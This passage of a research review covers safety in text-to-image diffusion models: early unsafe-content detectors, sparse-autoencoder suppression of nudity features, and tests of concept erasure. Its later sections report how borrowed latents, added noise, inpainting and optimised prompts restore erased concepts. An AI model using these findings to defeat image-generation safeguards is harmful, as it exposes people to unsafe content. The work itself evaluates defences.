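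FlowGuard smooths the thumbnail at step 20 of 50 and passes it to an image classifier pretrained on ordinary photographs. The developers trained this classifier further on thumbnails that five generators made from about 4,000 prompts, using labels that a vision-language model gave to the finished pictures. On test pictures labelled by people, FlowGuard was right 86% to 91% of the time for those five generators. It was right 74% to 89% of the time for four others, for which the developers fitted the linear map but didn't retrain the classifier. They didn't test adversarial prompts or compare FlowGuard with prompt filters.

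The activations of different networks have no common coordinates, so a probe for an internal concept would normally need retraining for each generator. But the latents of all nine generators can be turned into pictures, and this was enough for FlowGuard. Its accuracy also rose as the noise cleared, as one would expect of an image classifier. However, it needed 20 steps for these results, so they don't show that a thumbnail would be enough at step 5, where IGD takes its reading.

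Another detector was designed to imitate image classifiers. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026), a *latent safety probe* reads the preview *ẑ*<sub>0</sub> at every fifth step of 50 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. To train it, Han and Lee recorded 5,000 runs with prompts from I2P and COCO, decoded the previews into pixels, and scored them with NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service. The probe, a small convolutional network, learned to predict this score from the latent. Its AUROC was 0.96, and it missed 4% of the cases that the two classifiers flagged.

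These figures measure agreement with the image detectors, not with human judgement. The probe learned from those detectors, and Han and Lee acknowledge that it can't reliably find what they miss, and NudeNet misses many nudes. They don't compare the probe with prompt filters. Han and Lee report that a controller which uses the probe's scores to steer the picture reduced the share of flagged pictures from 41% to 21% on I2P prompts and from 49% to 17% on adversarial ones, but those results depend on the steering as well as the probe.

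*InGuard* (2026) describes a similar detector, which is trained first on photographs passed through the generator's encoder and then on generated latents. The paper shows one picture whose preview was recognisable by the third or fourth of nine steps. Han and Lee used CLIP to measure the similarity between previews and finished pictures, and it passed 0.90 with 15 steps left. Both findings support the objection for the middle and later steps, but they provide less evidence about the first few steps out of 50.

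### Whether cross-attention makes a difference

Wukong seems better able to answer the objection, because it relies on matrices that the generator itself uses to connect words with parts of the picture. If patches where a nude is forming match the word "sexual", the generator has some link between the two. Wukong shows such a match for one picture, and a similar one for a car.

When Liu and colleagues replaced the attention step with a plain average over all patches, the AUROC fell from 0.955 to 0.865 on their own prompts and from 0.877 to 0.805 on I2P. About four fifths of the margin above chance remained without the category words. The lost fifth may have little to do with what the words mean, because attention, unlike an average, also lets the probe concentrate on part of the picture. Replacing "sexual" and "violence" with unrelated words would separate the two effects.

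Removing the trained layers after the attention step lowered the scores more, to 0.781 and 0.725. Much of the detection therefore depends on what the probe itself learned. CLIP also classifies finished images by matching them with words, so even if a patch really matches a word, Wukong could still be an image classifier applied early.

### Subtracting the half-finished picture

A detector from October 2026 comes closer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, use the fact that classifier-free guidance runs the network twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without. Their method, CSTI, takes the difference between the two sets of activations:

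$$D_t=H_t^{\text{prompt}}-H_t^{\text{empty}}.$$

Both runs start from the same half-finished picture, so much of the picture's own contribution cancels out. CSTI then reduces each channel of *D<sub>t</sub>* to two numbers, its mean and its root mean square over all positions, and collects them at steps 5, 10 and 15. It compresses the collected numbers to 128 and applies a linear probe to the result. In the U-Nets, the activations come from the middle block, the bottleneck described in the previous section.

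Training used 144 plain examples of the concept and 256 harmless ones for each generator, with no adversarial prompts. The table shows the percentage of unsafe prompts that each detector caught on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with every detector set to flag 5% of harmless prompts. The first three detectors are text filters.

| | Nudity, I2P | Nudity, mean of three adversarial sets | Violence, I2P |
|---|---|---|---|
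| NSFW Text Classifier | 11 | 28 | 21 |
| Latent Guard | 20 | 55 | 19 |
| GuardT2I | 50 | 63 | 17 |
| IGD | 97 | 96 | 77 |
| Wukong | 87 | 85 | 77 |
| CSTI | 99 | 97 | 83 |

IGD's score on I2P may overstate its accuracy, because its developers trained it on prompts from that set. CSTI's results are more informative because its examples of nudity did not come from I2P, so it can't have succeeded by learning the style of the gallery. CSTI is also a simple classifier. An average over the raw latent would give it little more than the picture's overall colours, so much of what makes nudity detectable must come from the U-Net's processing. In SDXL, the share of nudity prompts that CSTI caught rose from 74% at the earliest layer tested to 98% at the middle block. More flexible classifiers did no better on average than the linear one.

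A linear probe can therefore detect nudity in the bottleneck, even for phrasings that weren't used to fit it. But after the subtraction, *D<sub>t</sub>* still contains the effect of the prompt, so the text encoder may already represent the different phrasings similarly. Latent Guard, which uses the encoder's output, caught only 20% of the I2P nudity prompts. That seems to count against this explanation, but Latent Guard was trained on different examples with a different method. A fair comparison would fit CSTI's linear probe to the prompt embeddings, using the same 400 examples.

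The subtraction is also imperfect. The network isn't linear, so its response to a prompt depends on the picture that is forming. By step 15, the difference may include the network's response to a visible body.

### Controls

Two controls could separate these explanations. The first runs the same probe on a copy of the generator with random weights. This network still passes on a scrambled version of the latent and the prompt, so the probe's accuracy would show how much it can extract when the generator has learned no concepts. The second shuffles the labels by concept, for example by calling cats and sofas "unsafe" and dogs and chairs "safe". If a probe learns this arbitrary division just as well, its success with the real labels mostly reflects its own flexibility. The papers on IGD, Wukong, FlowGuard and the latent safety probe report neither control.

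Some detectors take readings before the picture has formed. At the very first step the latent is pure noise, so any information about the concept in the activations must come from the prompt or from chance features of the noise. At this step, Wukong's AUROC was above 0.7 on all three of its main test sets, well above chance. But the best text filter scored 0.78 to 0.84 on the same sets, so the activations may have contained no more about the concept than the prompt did. CSTI caught 88% of nudity prompts from step 5 alone. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a similar early stage in transformers, where harmful content passes from text tokens to image tokens in the first few steps and the image tokens then mostly exchange information with each other.

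IGD's results don't fit the image-classifier explanation very well. Its accuracy was 91% at step 5, fell to 81% at step 15, and returned to 90% at step 50. If IGD were only recognising a picture, it should have improved steadily as the picture became clearer. Perhaps the signal comes mainly from the prompt at early steps and mainly from the picture at late ones. But predicted noise mixes the preview with the current latent in proportions that change at every step, which could also make some steps harder to read.

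IGD, Wukong and CSTI each partly tested on a different family of phrasings from the one used in training, by leaving adversarial prompts out of training. None of them compared names with descriptions of the same thing, as EMMA did for erased models. Adversarial prompts can also look very odd, and a detector might respond to the oddness rather than the harmful content. Testing it on harmless prompts that look equally odd would reveal this.

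A cleaner experiment could train three linear probes on prompts that contain the word "cat", then test them on descriptions of cats that avoid the word. One probe would read the prompt embeddings, another the activations at an early step, and the third the preview from that step. If the activation probe clearly outperformed both others, the network would have to be combining different phrasings in a way that neither the encoder nor a rough picture explains. None of these detectors has been tested this way. Even a positive result would show only that the pattern is shared across phrasings, not that it is causal.

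### Early detection as a defence

For a company that runs an image generator, it matters little whether a detector responds to a concept or to a low-resolution version of the picture. An early detector works on phrasings that no keyword list contains, leaves the pictures it accepts unchanged, and saves computation on the requests it blocks. CSTI decides after 15 of 50 steps, which cut the time spent on a blocked request by 61% to 72% in five generators. Wukong takes about 1.9 seconds to decide, compared with more than 10 seconds for generating a picture and then checking it.

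The main drawback is false alarms, which are most likely for harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as those for medical or artistic subjects. Li and colleagues tested this with 1,600 harmless prompts written to be close to forbidden content, after adapting the trainable detectors to 200 similar examples. CSTI wrongly flagged 5% of the prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, while IGD and Wukong flagged 16% to 20%.

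Even a 5% false positive rate is high when most requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are unsafe, and that a detector catches 99 of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It will block 495 harmless requests, which is five out of every six it blocks. A provider could block fewer harmless requests by using the early detector only to decide which pictures to check more closely once they are finished, but it would then lose the time saving.

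## Sparse features for nudity

A probe like the one in CSTI finds only the pattern that best separates its labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns, usually without labels, to rewrite the whole of each activation as a sum of a few *features* from a large learned dictionary. A researcher can look for the features that are active when a concept appears, then remove them from the sum while the generator is making a picture. If the generator had a single representation of nudity, we might expect one feature to be active for it however the prompt was worded, and removing that feature should leave a clothed person.

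### Writing an activation as a sum

An SAE takes the activation *x* at one position in the picture and computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_i z_i\,d_i .$$

The first half, the encoder, scores each feature using one row of *W*<sub>enc</sub>, and TopK keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the others to zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies the dictionary vector *d<sub>i</sub>* of each remaining feature by its score and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder, the dictionary and the offset *b* to make the reconstruction error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² small, and a further loss term revives features that have stopped activating. The dictionary has many more features than *x* has numbers, so without the limit of *k* the SAE could reconstruct any activation perfectly from meaningless features.

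This example uses an invented activation with three numbers, *x* = (3.08, 3.94, 2.00), and a dictionary of four features. We set *b* to zero, use the same vectors for the encoder as for the dictionary, and keep the top two scores.

| Feature | Dictionary vector | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Sofa | (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Lamp | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.76 | 0 |
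| Dog | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.10 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2), and the squared error is 0.01. Setting the cat feature to zero leaves (0, 0, 2), which is the sofa feature's contribution.

The names in the first column are a researcher's interpretation. A larger dictionary might have produced separate features for a cat's face and its fur, an effect researchers call feature splitting. The number of features for a concept therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the generator.

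### SAeUron

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained SAEs on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to draw 20 kinds of object in 50 styles. They removed the cross-attention blocks one at a time to find which removal most damaged objects and which most damaged styles, then trained an SAE on the output of each of those two blocks. Both blocks are in the second half of the U-Net. Each outputs a 16 by 16 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position, and the SAE treats every position as a separate example. A single dictionary of 20,480 features covers all 50 denoising steps, with about 32 features active at each position. The reconstructions miss 18% to 20% of the variation in the activations, so the method cannot detect anything the network represents in that remainder.

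To find the features for a concept *c*, the program records activations for prompts with the concept and prompts without it. It gives feature *i* the score

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j\mu_j(c)}-\frac{\mu_i(\text{not }c)}{\sum_j\mu_j(\text{not }c)},$$

where *μ<sub>i</sub>* is the feature's average activation at a given step. If a feature accounts for 3% of all feature activation on cat prompts and 0.5% on the others, its score is 0.025. Dividing by the totals keeps features that are active for everything from dominating the ranking. The program selects the features above a chosen percentile, which came to one per style and an average of 1.9 per object.

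While the model makes a picture, the program checks whether each selected feature is more active than its overall average. Where it is, the program multiplies the activation by the feature's average on the concept and by a negative number *γ*. It also adds back the part of *x* that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the net change is

$$x'=x+\sum_{i\in F}\big(\gamma\,\mu_i(c)-1\big)\,z_i\,d_i,$$

where *F* contains the selected features that passed the check. This goes further than removing the feature. If *γμ* is −1 in the example above, the cat's score changes from 5 to −5 and the activation becomes (−2.92, −4.06, 2.00), as far from "no cat" as before but on the opposite side.

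Suppression removed the target object 84% of the time, and a classifier still recognised 90% of the other objects. Prompts designed to defeat erasure seldom brought back a style. According to the classifier, they brought back objects much more often, but Cywiński and Deja argue that its labels were often arbitrary because the picture no longer contained any object. The CLIP similarity between the picture and the object's name barely changed, from 0.233 to 0.240.

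Two of Cywiński and Deja's experiments bear on whether the features depend on words. In the first, guidance ran the model both with and without the prompt, and a simple classifier could identify the object from the selected features in the run without it. The prompt had shaped the half-finished picture but wasn't an input to these activations, so the features must respond at least partly to what is in the picture. In the second, they gave the model an empty prompt and added the dictionary vectors for a style, and the pictures took on that style. These vectors can thus produce a visual effect without any words in the prompt. The published examples of this cover only styles, which are the easiest case for SAEs.

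### Is nudity one feature?

*SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) compares SAeUron with its own method on nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives NudeNet's detections in images generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts.

| | Features suppressed | All exposed parts | Without armpits, bellies and feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 743 | 362 |
| SAeUron | 205 | 18 | 8 |
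| SAEmnesia | 1 | 47 | 18 |
| SAEmnesia | 2 | 9 | 5 |

SAeUron selects features by percentile, and the 205 features selected for nudity are almost exactly 1% of 20,480. The number probably reflects a cutoff at the top 1% of the ranking rather than how many features in an ordinary dictionary represent nudity. Many of the 205 may contribute little, and the comparison doesn't show how the detections fall as the number of features rises from one to 205.

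SAEmnesia starts from an SAE trained without labels, assigns each concept the feature that already scores highest for it, and continues training with labels taken from the prompts. The main addition to the loss is

$$L_{\text{assign}}=-\log\sigma(v_c),$$

where *v<sub>c</sub>* is the assigned feature's score before TopK and *σ* squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The program adds this term whenever the concept's label is present. A score of 0 costs 0.69 and a score of 5 costs 0.007, so training pushes the feature to be strongly active for its concept. Another term penalises activity in general, which discourages other features from sharing the work. A third reduces correlations between the features for objects and those for styles.

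After this training, the top score for flowers rose from 0.017 to 0.040, and a single feature could identify objects almost as well as the whole dictionary. Both results show that the training worked, but they aren't findings about the generator, whose weights never changed. Suppose the generator represents a cat with pattern *a* when the prompt names it, and with pattern *b*, at right angles to *a*, when the prompt only describes it. An encoder row that points along *a* + *b* responds to both patterns, and labels covering both phrasings would push training towards such a row. The dictionary would then contain one cat feature even though the generator had two patterns.

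A test on unlabelled concepts supports this explanation. When Cassano and colleagues labelled only half of the styles, SAEmnesia removed the other half 53% of the time, compared with 51% for SAeUron. When they labelled every style, SAEmnesia's removal rate was 97%. Supervision therefore concentrated the labelled concepts and did little for the rest.

The result with two features is also hard to interpret. The labelled examples of nudity came from only two prompts, one naming a nude man and the other a nude woman, so the two features may just match these two kinds of example. The suppression was also about twelve times as strong with two features as with one, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 47 detections to 9 came from the second feature and how much from the greater strength.

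*Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for a single nudity feature. It used public SAEs, trained without concept labels, for SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL that needs only one to four steps. In the examples shown, suppressing one feature removed nudity, whereas suppressing any one of the five most active features for "church" did not remove the church. In a wider analysis, nudity also occupied fewer features than churches or parachutes. Nudity may therefore be fairly concentrated in this model's features even when the SAEs are trained without supervision, though a few sample pictures can't show that suppressing one feature works for every prompt.

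### Male and female nudity

If one feature covers nudity in general, suppressing it should affect nude men and nude women alike. In *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. Their method, SAEParate, adds a layer to the encoder and a loss that makes the features of two examples more alike if they have the same label and less alike if they don't. Training gives more weight to the parts of the picture that attend to the concept's own words. Unlike in SAEmnesia, a concept can still occupy several features.

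Kim and colleagues trained the SAE on activations from 5,000 everyday captions and a small number of prompts that named nude men or women. They used simple prompts of the same kind to choose the features for each target, then tested the result on sexual prompts from I2P. The table shows how many exposed breasts and genitals NudeNet classified as female or male.

| | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 340 | 14 |
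| SAeUron, erasing nude women | 253 | 19 |
| SAeUron, erasing nude men | 242 | 15 |
| SAEParate, erasing nude women | 89 | 14 |
| SAEParate, erasing nude men | 266 | 0 |

When aimed at female nudity, SAEParate removed 74% of the female detections without reducing the male ones. An edit that only spoiled pictures or deleted people would probably have reduced both. The edit aimed at male nudity was less selective, removing all 14 male detections but also 74 female ones. With so few male detections to begin with, the percentages for men are unreliable.

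The SAE again learned the distinction it displayed from labels, and the small effect of SAeUron suggests that an ordinary dictionary separates male and female nudity much less well. But the labels can't create the effect on the picture. If the generator used exactly the same activations for male and female nudity, no dictionary could tell them apart. However, a nude woman also differs from a nude man in ways unrelated to nudity, such as hair and build, so the features for nude women may partly be features for women. Counting only exposed body parts can't rule this out. Overall quality on ordinary captions stayed close to the original model's, so severe damage to images of clothed women is unlikely, but a direct test would prompt the edited model for such images.

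Most of this work uses U-Nets. In a preliminary test on a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which is a transformer, SAEParate removed 72% of target objects, but a classifier recognised only 60% of the other objects. The classifier had been trained on pictures from a different model, so its errors account for some of the loss. Kim and colleagues point out that in a model like Stable Diffusion 3.5, the text tokens may bring the concept back after an edit to the image tokens.

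### Finding a feature and changing it

A low count of exposed body parts can also mean that the edit ruined the pictures. The SAEmnesia group examined this in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli et al., 2026) by comparing activations before and after suppression for the 20 objects. With a typical setting of *γ*, about 28% of the values fell outside their original range for both SAeUron and SAEmnesia. Activation vectors normally had a length of around 100, but some reached 1,000 after suppression.

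The toy activation, for example, has a length of 5.4. If *γμ* is −5, the cat's score changes from 5 to −25 and the activation becomes (−14.92, −20.06, 2.00), with a length of about 25. The generator's later layers never received such an input in training, so we have no reason to expect them to produce a sensible picture without a cat.

A vision-language model found artifacts, such as grey blobs and ghostly outlines, in 57% of SAeUron's pictures, 50% of SAEmnesia's and 2% of the unedited model's. It probably undercounted them. In a sample of 150 pictures, 18 people judged by majority vote that 91% of SAEmnesia's had artifacts, while the vision-language model flagged 40%.

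The features were good at locating objects, however. In the examples, their activity was scattered in the early steps and became concentrated on the object as the picture formed. Cassano and colleagues therefore used the features only as detectors. Wherever a selected feature was unusually active, they replaced the whole activation there and at neighbouring positions with activations from random positions in the same picture where the features were inactive. The generator itself produced these replacements, so their values stay in the normal range. Artifacts fell to about 16% for both methods, and the share of objects removed changed little. Excluding ties, people preferred the picture made by replacement to the one from SAEmnesia 95% of the time.

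Suppression did more damage for nudity. Suppressing SAEmnesia's one feature produced artifacts in 98% of the pictures, and replacement reduced this to 40%. NudeNet made 47 detections in total with suppression and 27 with replacement, or 18 and 7 if armpits, bellies and feet are excluded. SAEmnesia's count of 47 is poor evidence that the feature controls nudity selectively, because NudeNet can detect little in a badly damaged picture. Replacement gave a lower count even though its pictures were much cleaner, which suggests that the feature does locate nude bodies. But replacement overwrites everything at those positions, so it would work just as well with a feature that detected bodies but that the generator never used. The result is therefore evidence that nudity is readable, not that the feature is causal.

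The same problem may explain why results for SAeUron vary so much. It removed nearly 99% of exposed female breasts and genitals in the comparison published with SAEmnesia, but only 26% in the one by Kim and colleagues, who trained its dictionary on different captions. Xiahou and colleagues found that it removed nudity from every picture in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but image quality was very poor. SAeUron scored 310 on a standard measure of the distance between sets of pictures, where lower is better, while four other methods scored between 91 and 102. On SDXL-Turbo with four steps, image quality was better, but it removed nudity from only 25% of the pictures, and 12% of the unedited model's pictures already had none. On two sets of adversarial prompts for the same model, it lowered the share of nude pictures from 42% to 12% and from 37% to 18%. Weak suppression may leave the nudity in place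 and strong suppression may destroy the picture, with only a narrow range of usable strengths between them.

### The feature and the body

Xiahou and colleagues train the edit into the model, so the SAE doesn't have to run during generation. They suppress the selected features once, on about 50 prompts for the concept, and record the edited block's output. They then train the block to produce that output by itself, and to keep its original output on prompts without the concept. On SDXL-Turbo with four steps, a classifier found no nudity in 98% of the pictures, compared with 12% before training.

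In some of these pictures the person also disappeared. In others, particularly those from adversarial prompts, the person remained and was clothed. Xiahou and colleagues attribute the disappearances partly to strong suppression and partly to the lack of a replacement. They argue that ESD and UCE steer the model towards an alternative, while their own method only suppresses features. They report that milder suppression helps and that the edited model still draws people for other prompts.

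So the model could still draw people after the edit, but the edit did more than put clothes on nude figures. Bae and colleagues got a similar mixture of clothed figures and empty scenes when they deleted components of cross-attention. One explanation is that the feature stands for "nude person" as a whole, so suppressing it removes what prompts the model to draw anyone. This fits the feature's location in a block that earlier research linked to the picture's overall composition. Another explanation is that the model assembles a nude from skin, pose and body shape, and the feature is active for some of these parts.

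These explanations predict different side effects. If the feature represents nudity as a whole, it should be nearly inactive for swimmers, wrestlers and medical drawings, and suppressing it should not affect them, but if it represents parts of nudity, it should be active for all of them. Everyday captions are a weak test because few of them describe bare skin. Measuring the feature on these borderline cases would show more about what it represents than another count on I2P.

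### Named prompts and implicit ones

SAEmnesia and SAEParate derived their features for nudity from prompts that named it, then tested on I2P, where most prompts seem to be implicit. The results are therefore relevant to whether a pattern is shared across phrasings, though none of the papers reports named and implicit prompts separately.

SAeUron's results suggest that its nudity features were active even when a prompt only implied nudity. The method changes an activation only where a selected feature is more active than average, so it can change a picture only if at least one of those features was active. Detections, excluding armpits, bellies and feet, fell from 362 to 8. Unless implicit prompts produced almost none of the original detections, some of the features must have been active for them too. But SAeUron uses 205 features, so different ones may have been active for different phrasings,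 and some may respond to any bare skin. The single features in SAEmnesia and Concept Acupuncturist would allow a better test if someone recorded their activity separately for prompts that name nudity and prompts that only imply it.

As with the early detectors, activity in the first few steps would be more informative, because by the middle steps the features may just be responding to a nude body already visible in the image. Kim and colleagues come closest to testing different wordings directly, but they tested combinations of an object and a style rather than nudity. When they reworded the prompts with synonyms and freer descriptions of the style, the share of targets removed fell only from 86% to 81%.

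Whether the features persist after someone erases the keyword is a separate question, which a method called SAE-Audit addresses by putting the original model's features back into an erased model. Xiahou and colleagues made a simpler comparison. They ran the original model's SAE on each erased model and measured how similar the average feature activations were before and after erasure, first for nudity prompts (*s<sub>c</sub>*) and then for unrelated ones (*s<sub>u</sub>*). They combined the two as

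$$\frac{(1-s_c)+s_u}{2}.$$

UCE scored 0.51, which they read as limited erasure with little effect on anything else. That would be right if both similarities were close to 1, meaning the features for nudity had survived. But the score is also 0.5 if both are 0, meaning the edit had disrupted everything. The two similarities would have to be reported separately to show whether the nudity features were still active after UCE had supposedly erased the word. Their own method scored 0.93, as expected, since it trains the model to change these features.

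## Testing erased models with images instead of words

Most tests of an erased model begin with a prompt. If the concept doesn't appear in the picture, the model may have lost the ability to draw it, or that prompt may no longer lead to it. The picture looks much the same in both cases. Even random letters produce a coherent image, so a coherent picture of something else is weak evidence that the concept is gone. Several researchers have therefore supplied part of the concept as an image: a picture with a hole in it, a picture partly generated by the original model, or starting noise computed from a finished picture. If the erasure only cut the link from the keyword, the model should still be able to draw the concept from these inputs.

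### Avoidance and removal

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025; not the group that developed MACE) distinguish two possible effects of erasure. In *avoidance*, the edit redirects the prompt's guidance, but the model's knowledge of the concept remains. In *removal*, the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept under any input. Since the tests assess only pictures, "knowledge" has to mean the ability to draw the concept.

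A standard identity from probability makes the difference clearer. For a picture *x* and a prompt *c*,

$$p(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(c\mid x).$$

Removal changes the first factor, which is how likely the model is to produce the picture without a prompt, and avoidance changes the second, which is how well the prompt fits the picture.

Suppose a model draws only cats, dogs and sofas, and the word "cat" fits them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.01. An avoiding edit lowers the probability for cats to 0.001 and sets the other two to 0.02. A removing edit leaves these probabilities unchanged but makes cats a hundred times rarer. The table gives the resulting shares of cats, dogs and sofas, in that order.

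| | No prompt | Prompt "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20%, 30%, 50% | 90%, 7.5%, 2.5% |
| Avoidance | 20%, 30%, 50% | 1%, 37%, 62% |
| Removal | 0.2%, 37%, 62% | 7%, 70%, 23% |

Someone who tested only the prompt "cat" would prefer the avoidance edit, although that model still draws cats a fifth of the time when given no prompt. After removal, the prompt still favours whatever is most like a cat, so most of the pictures show dogs, whereas after avoidance the prompt has little effect and the pictures resemble the usual mixture.

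Lu and colleagues looked for this difference by tracking the pictures a model generated from an erased name as the erasure grew stronger. They expected gradient ascent and task vectors, among other methods, to remove concepts. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so that the network gets worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. With both methods, the pictures moved steadily away from the concept and often settled on one substitute, while the two variants of ESD produced more varied pictures. This is suggestive, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can also lead to a consistent substitute, as Concept Ablation is designed to do.

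### Finishing a picture that another model began

The main experiments covered seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects (including churches, chainsaws and springer spaniels) and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. A classifier detected whether each object appeared. The percentages below cover only the objects, because the styles had no comparable classifier.

In the most informative test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps with the concept's name as the prompt, and the erased model then completes the partly finished latent. The fourth column of results comes from a separate test that adds random noise during generation. The last column shows how often each model could still draw the other concepts on the list.

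| | Name only | After 5 borrowed steps | After 10 borrowed steps | With added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

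When the original model runs the first five steps of a picture and an erased model finishes it, the model erased with UCE draws the erased object in 42.7% of cases and the one erased with gradient ascent in 1.1%. The original model draws the object in 78.0% of cases when it completes its own pictures. Both erased models had rarely drawn it from a prompt alone. When Lu and colleagues optimised the text input instead, UCE's rate rose from 4.4% to 71.2%, while gradient ascent's stayed at 0.6%.

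The low scores for gradient ascent show that starting from a borrowed latent doesn't guarantee success. General damage to the models can't explain these scores, because the same models drew unrelated concepts 52.2% of the time. But gradient ascent trains the network to make errors on noisy pictures of the concept, and a borrowed latent is such a picture, so failing to complete it is close to what the network was trained to do. To make errors on churches but not on chainsaws, the network must also respond to the two differently, so a detectable pattern for churches may well survive in a model that can't draw them.

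Comparing ESD-x, which changes only cross-attention, with ESD-u, which changes the rest of the U-Net, gives more evidence about where a concept might be. The two do about equally well on unrelated concepts. When the original model runs five more steps before the erased model takes over, the rate rises by 17 points for ESD-x but by only 4 for ESD-u. The longer the original model works on the picture, the less the result depends on the prompt and the more on how the erased model continues the partial image. That ability seems to survive better when erasure changes only cross-attention, as we would expect if part of the concept lies outside the layers that process the text.

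In this study, UCE redirected each name to the empty prompt, so a useful control would be to have the original model start an image with the prompt "church" and finish it with an empty prompt. If it drew a church about 43% of the time, UCE's result would be what we'd expect from a model that had lost only the effect of the word. A much higher rate would suggest that UCE had damaged the concept or was steering the model away from it.

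Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of test earlier, in *Unlearning or Concealment?*. In their examples, the original model did the first quarter of the image generation and the erased model finished it. Van Gogh's style returned after erasure with ESD-x, and a fantasy illustrator's dragons returned after Concept Ablation. They concluded that the methods conceal concepts rather than remove them. Another of their opening examples tested nudity with a different erasure method, and the concept did not return.

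That example matters because Lu and colleagues tested no unsafe concepts, and they describe abstract concepts such as violence as beyond the scope of their study. We can't assume that nudity would behave like a church. The first few steps mainly settle the outlines, which are much of what makes a building look like a church, but a person's outline may not determine whether the finished figure will be clothed.

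The last column of the table shows that, in general, the methods that best prevented an erased model from completing the concept did the most harm to unrelated concepts. On those concepts, the original model scored 78.0% and UCE scored 75.0%, but gradient ascent scored 52.2%, about a third lower than the original. STEREO did almost as much damage. A church and a chainsaw have few parts in common, so this damage probably comes from crude training and is little evidence that models assemble concepts from shared parts.

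### Added noise and many attempts

The noise test uses the erased name as the prompt, without a picture of the concept, and adds extra random noise after each step so that generation can stray further from its usual course. The idea is that an avoiding model has only been steered around the concept, so the noise may bring it back.

With this test, the concept appeared in 21.9% of UCE's pictures and 30.7% of ESD-x's. But the program made 24 versions for each prompt, with different amounts of noise, and kept the one that CLIP scored as closest to the concept. This selection alone could produce a large increase. If each picture had an independent 4.4% chance of showing the concept, as UCE's did without the added noise, 66% of sets of 24 would contain at least one picture that showed it. UCE's actual rate was lower, perhaps because the successes are concentrated in a few concepts.

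Lu and colleagues also report that an ordinary sampler, which adds the usual amount of randomness, produced the concept in about 17% of pictures for UCE, 20% for ESD-x and 13% for ESD-u. The extra noise therefore adds 5, 10 and 15 percentage points, provided the ordinary sampler had the same number of attempts.

The paper's proof sketch doesn't settle whether the concept survives erasure, because it assumes that a weak signal of the concept remains in the erased model. It shows that added noise gives the concept a probability above zero, but that would be true of any model, even one never trained on the concept, because random noise can take any value. The proof doesn't establish whether the probability is high enough to notice, which is what matters.

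### Filling in a hole

In the remaining test, the erased model fills in the missing centre of a picture that shows the concept. Lu and colleagues reason that a model without knowledge of the concept shouldn't be able to do this correctly.

The classifier then judges the whole picture. It recognised the concept in 77.7% of cases with the original model, 69.1% with UCE and 61.7% with gradient ascent. The last figure is hard to believe as a measure of what gradient ascent left behind, since the same models drew the concept from its name only 0.6% of the time. The figure is probably high because the hole is small, at 225 by 225 pixels in a 512 by 512 picture, or 19% of the area. Even if the erased model fills the hole badly, most of a garbage truck is still visible around it, and the model drew none of that part.

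Interpreting these figures would require running the classifier on the same pictures with a grey square or an unrelated texture in the hole. If it still recognised the concept 60% of the time, the scores for all seven methods, from 61.7% to 69.1%, would be close to what the surroundings alone produce.

CLIP scores for the hole alone are better evidence. They were 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 23.9 for ESD-u. The classifier, applied to the whole picture, gave ESD-u and UCE almost the same result, but ESD-u's CLIP score for the hole was lower than gradient ascent's. Ordinary pictures that the gradient ascent model made from an erased name scored 24.3, and the classifier recognised almost none of them. The gradient ascent and ESD-u models therefore seem to have put little of the concept into the hole, though a score for part of a picture isn't strictly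 comparable with a score for a whole one.

Even a good result inside the hole would be ambiguous. For instance, the task-vector model filled in a recognisable part of *The Starry Night*. It may have kept some knowledge of Van Gogh's style, or it may have just continued the colours and brushstrokes at the edge of the hole, as a model might do for a painter it had never encountered.

### From a picture back to noise

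An older study, *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024), started from a finished picture. It examined nine erasure methods and six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and a fish called the tench. Not every method had a model for every concept.

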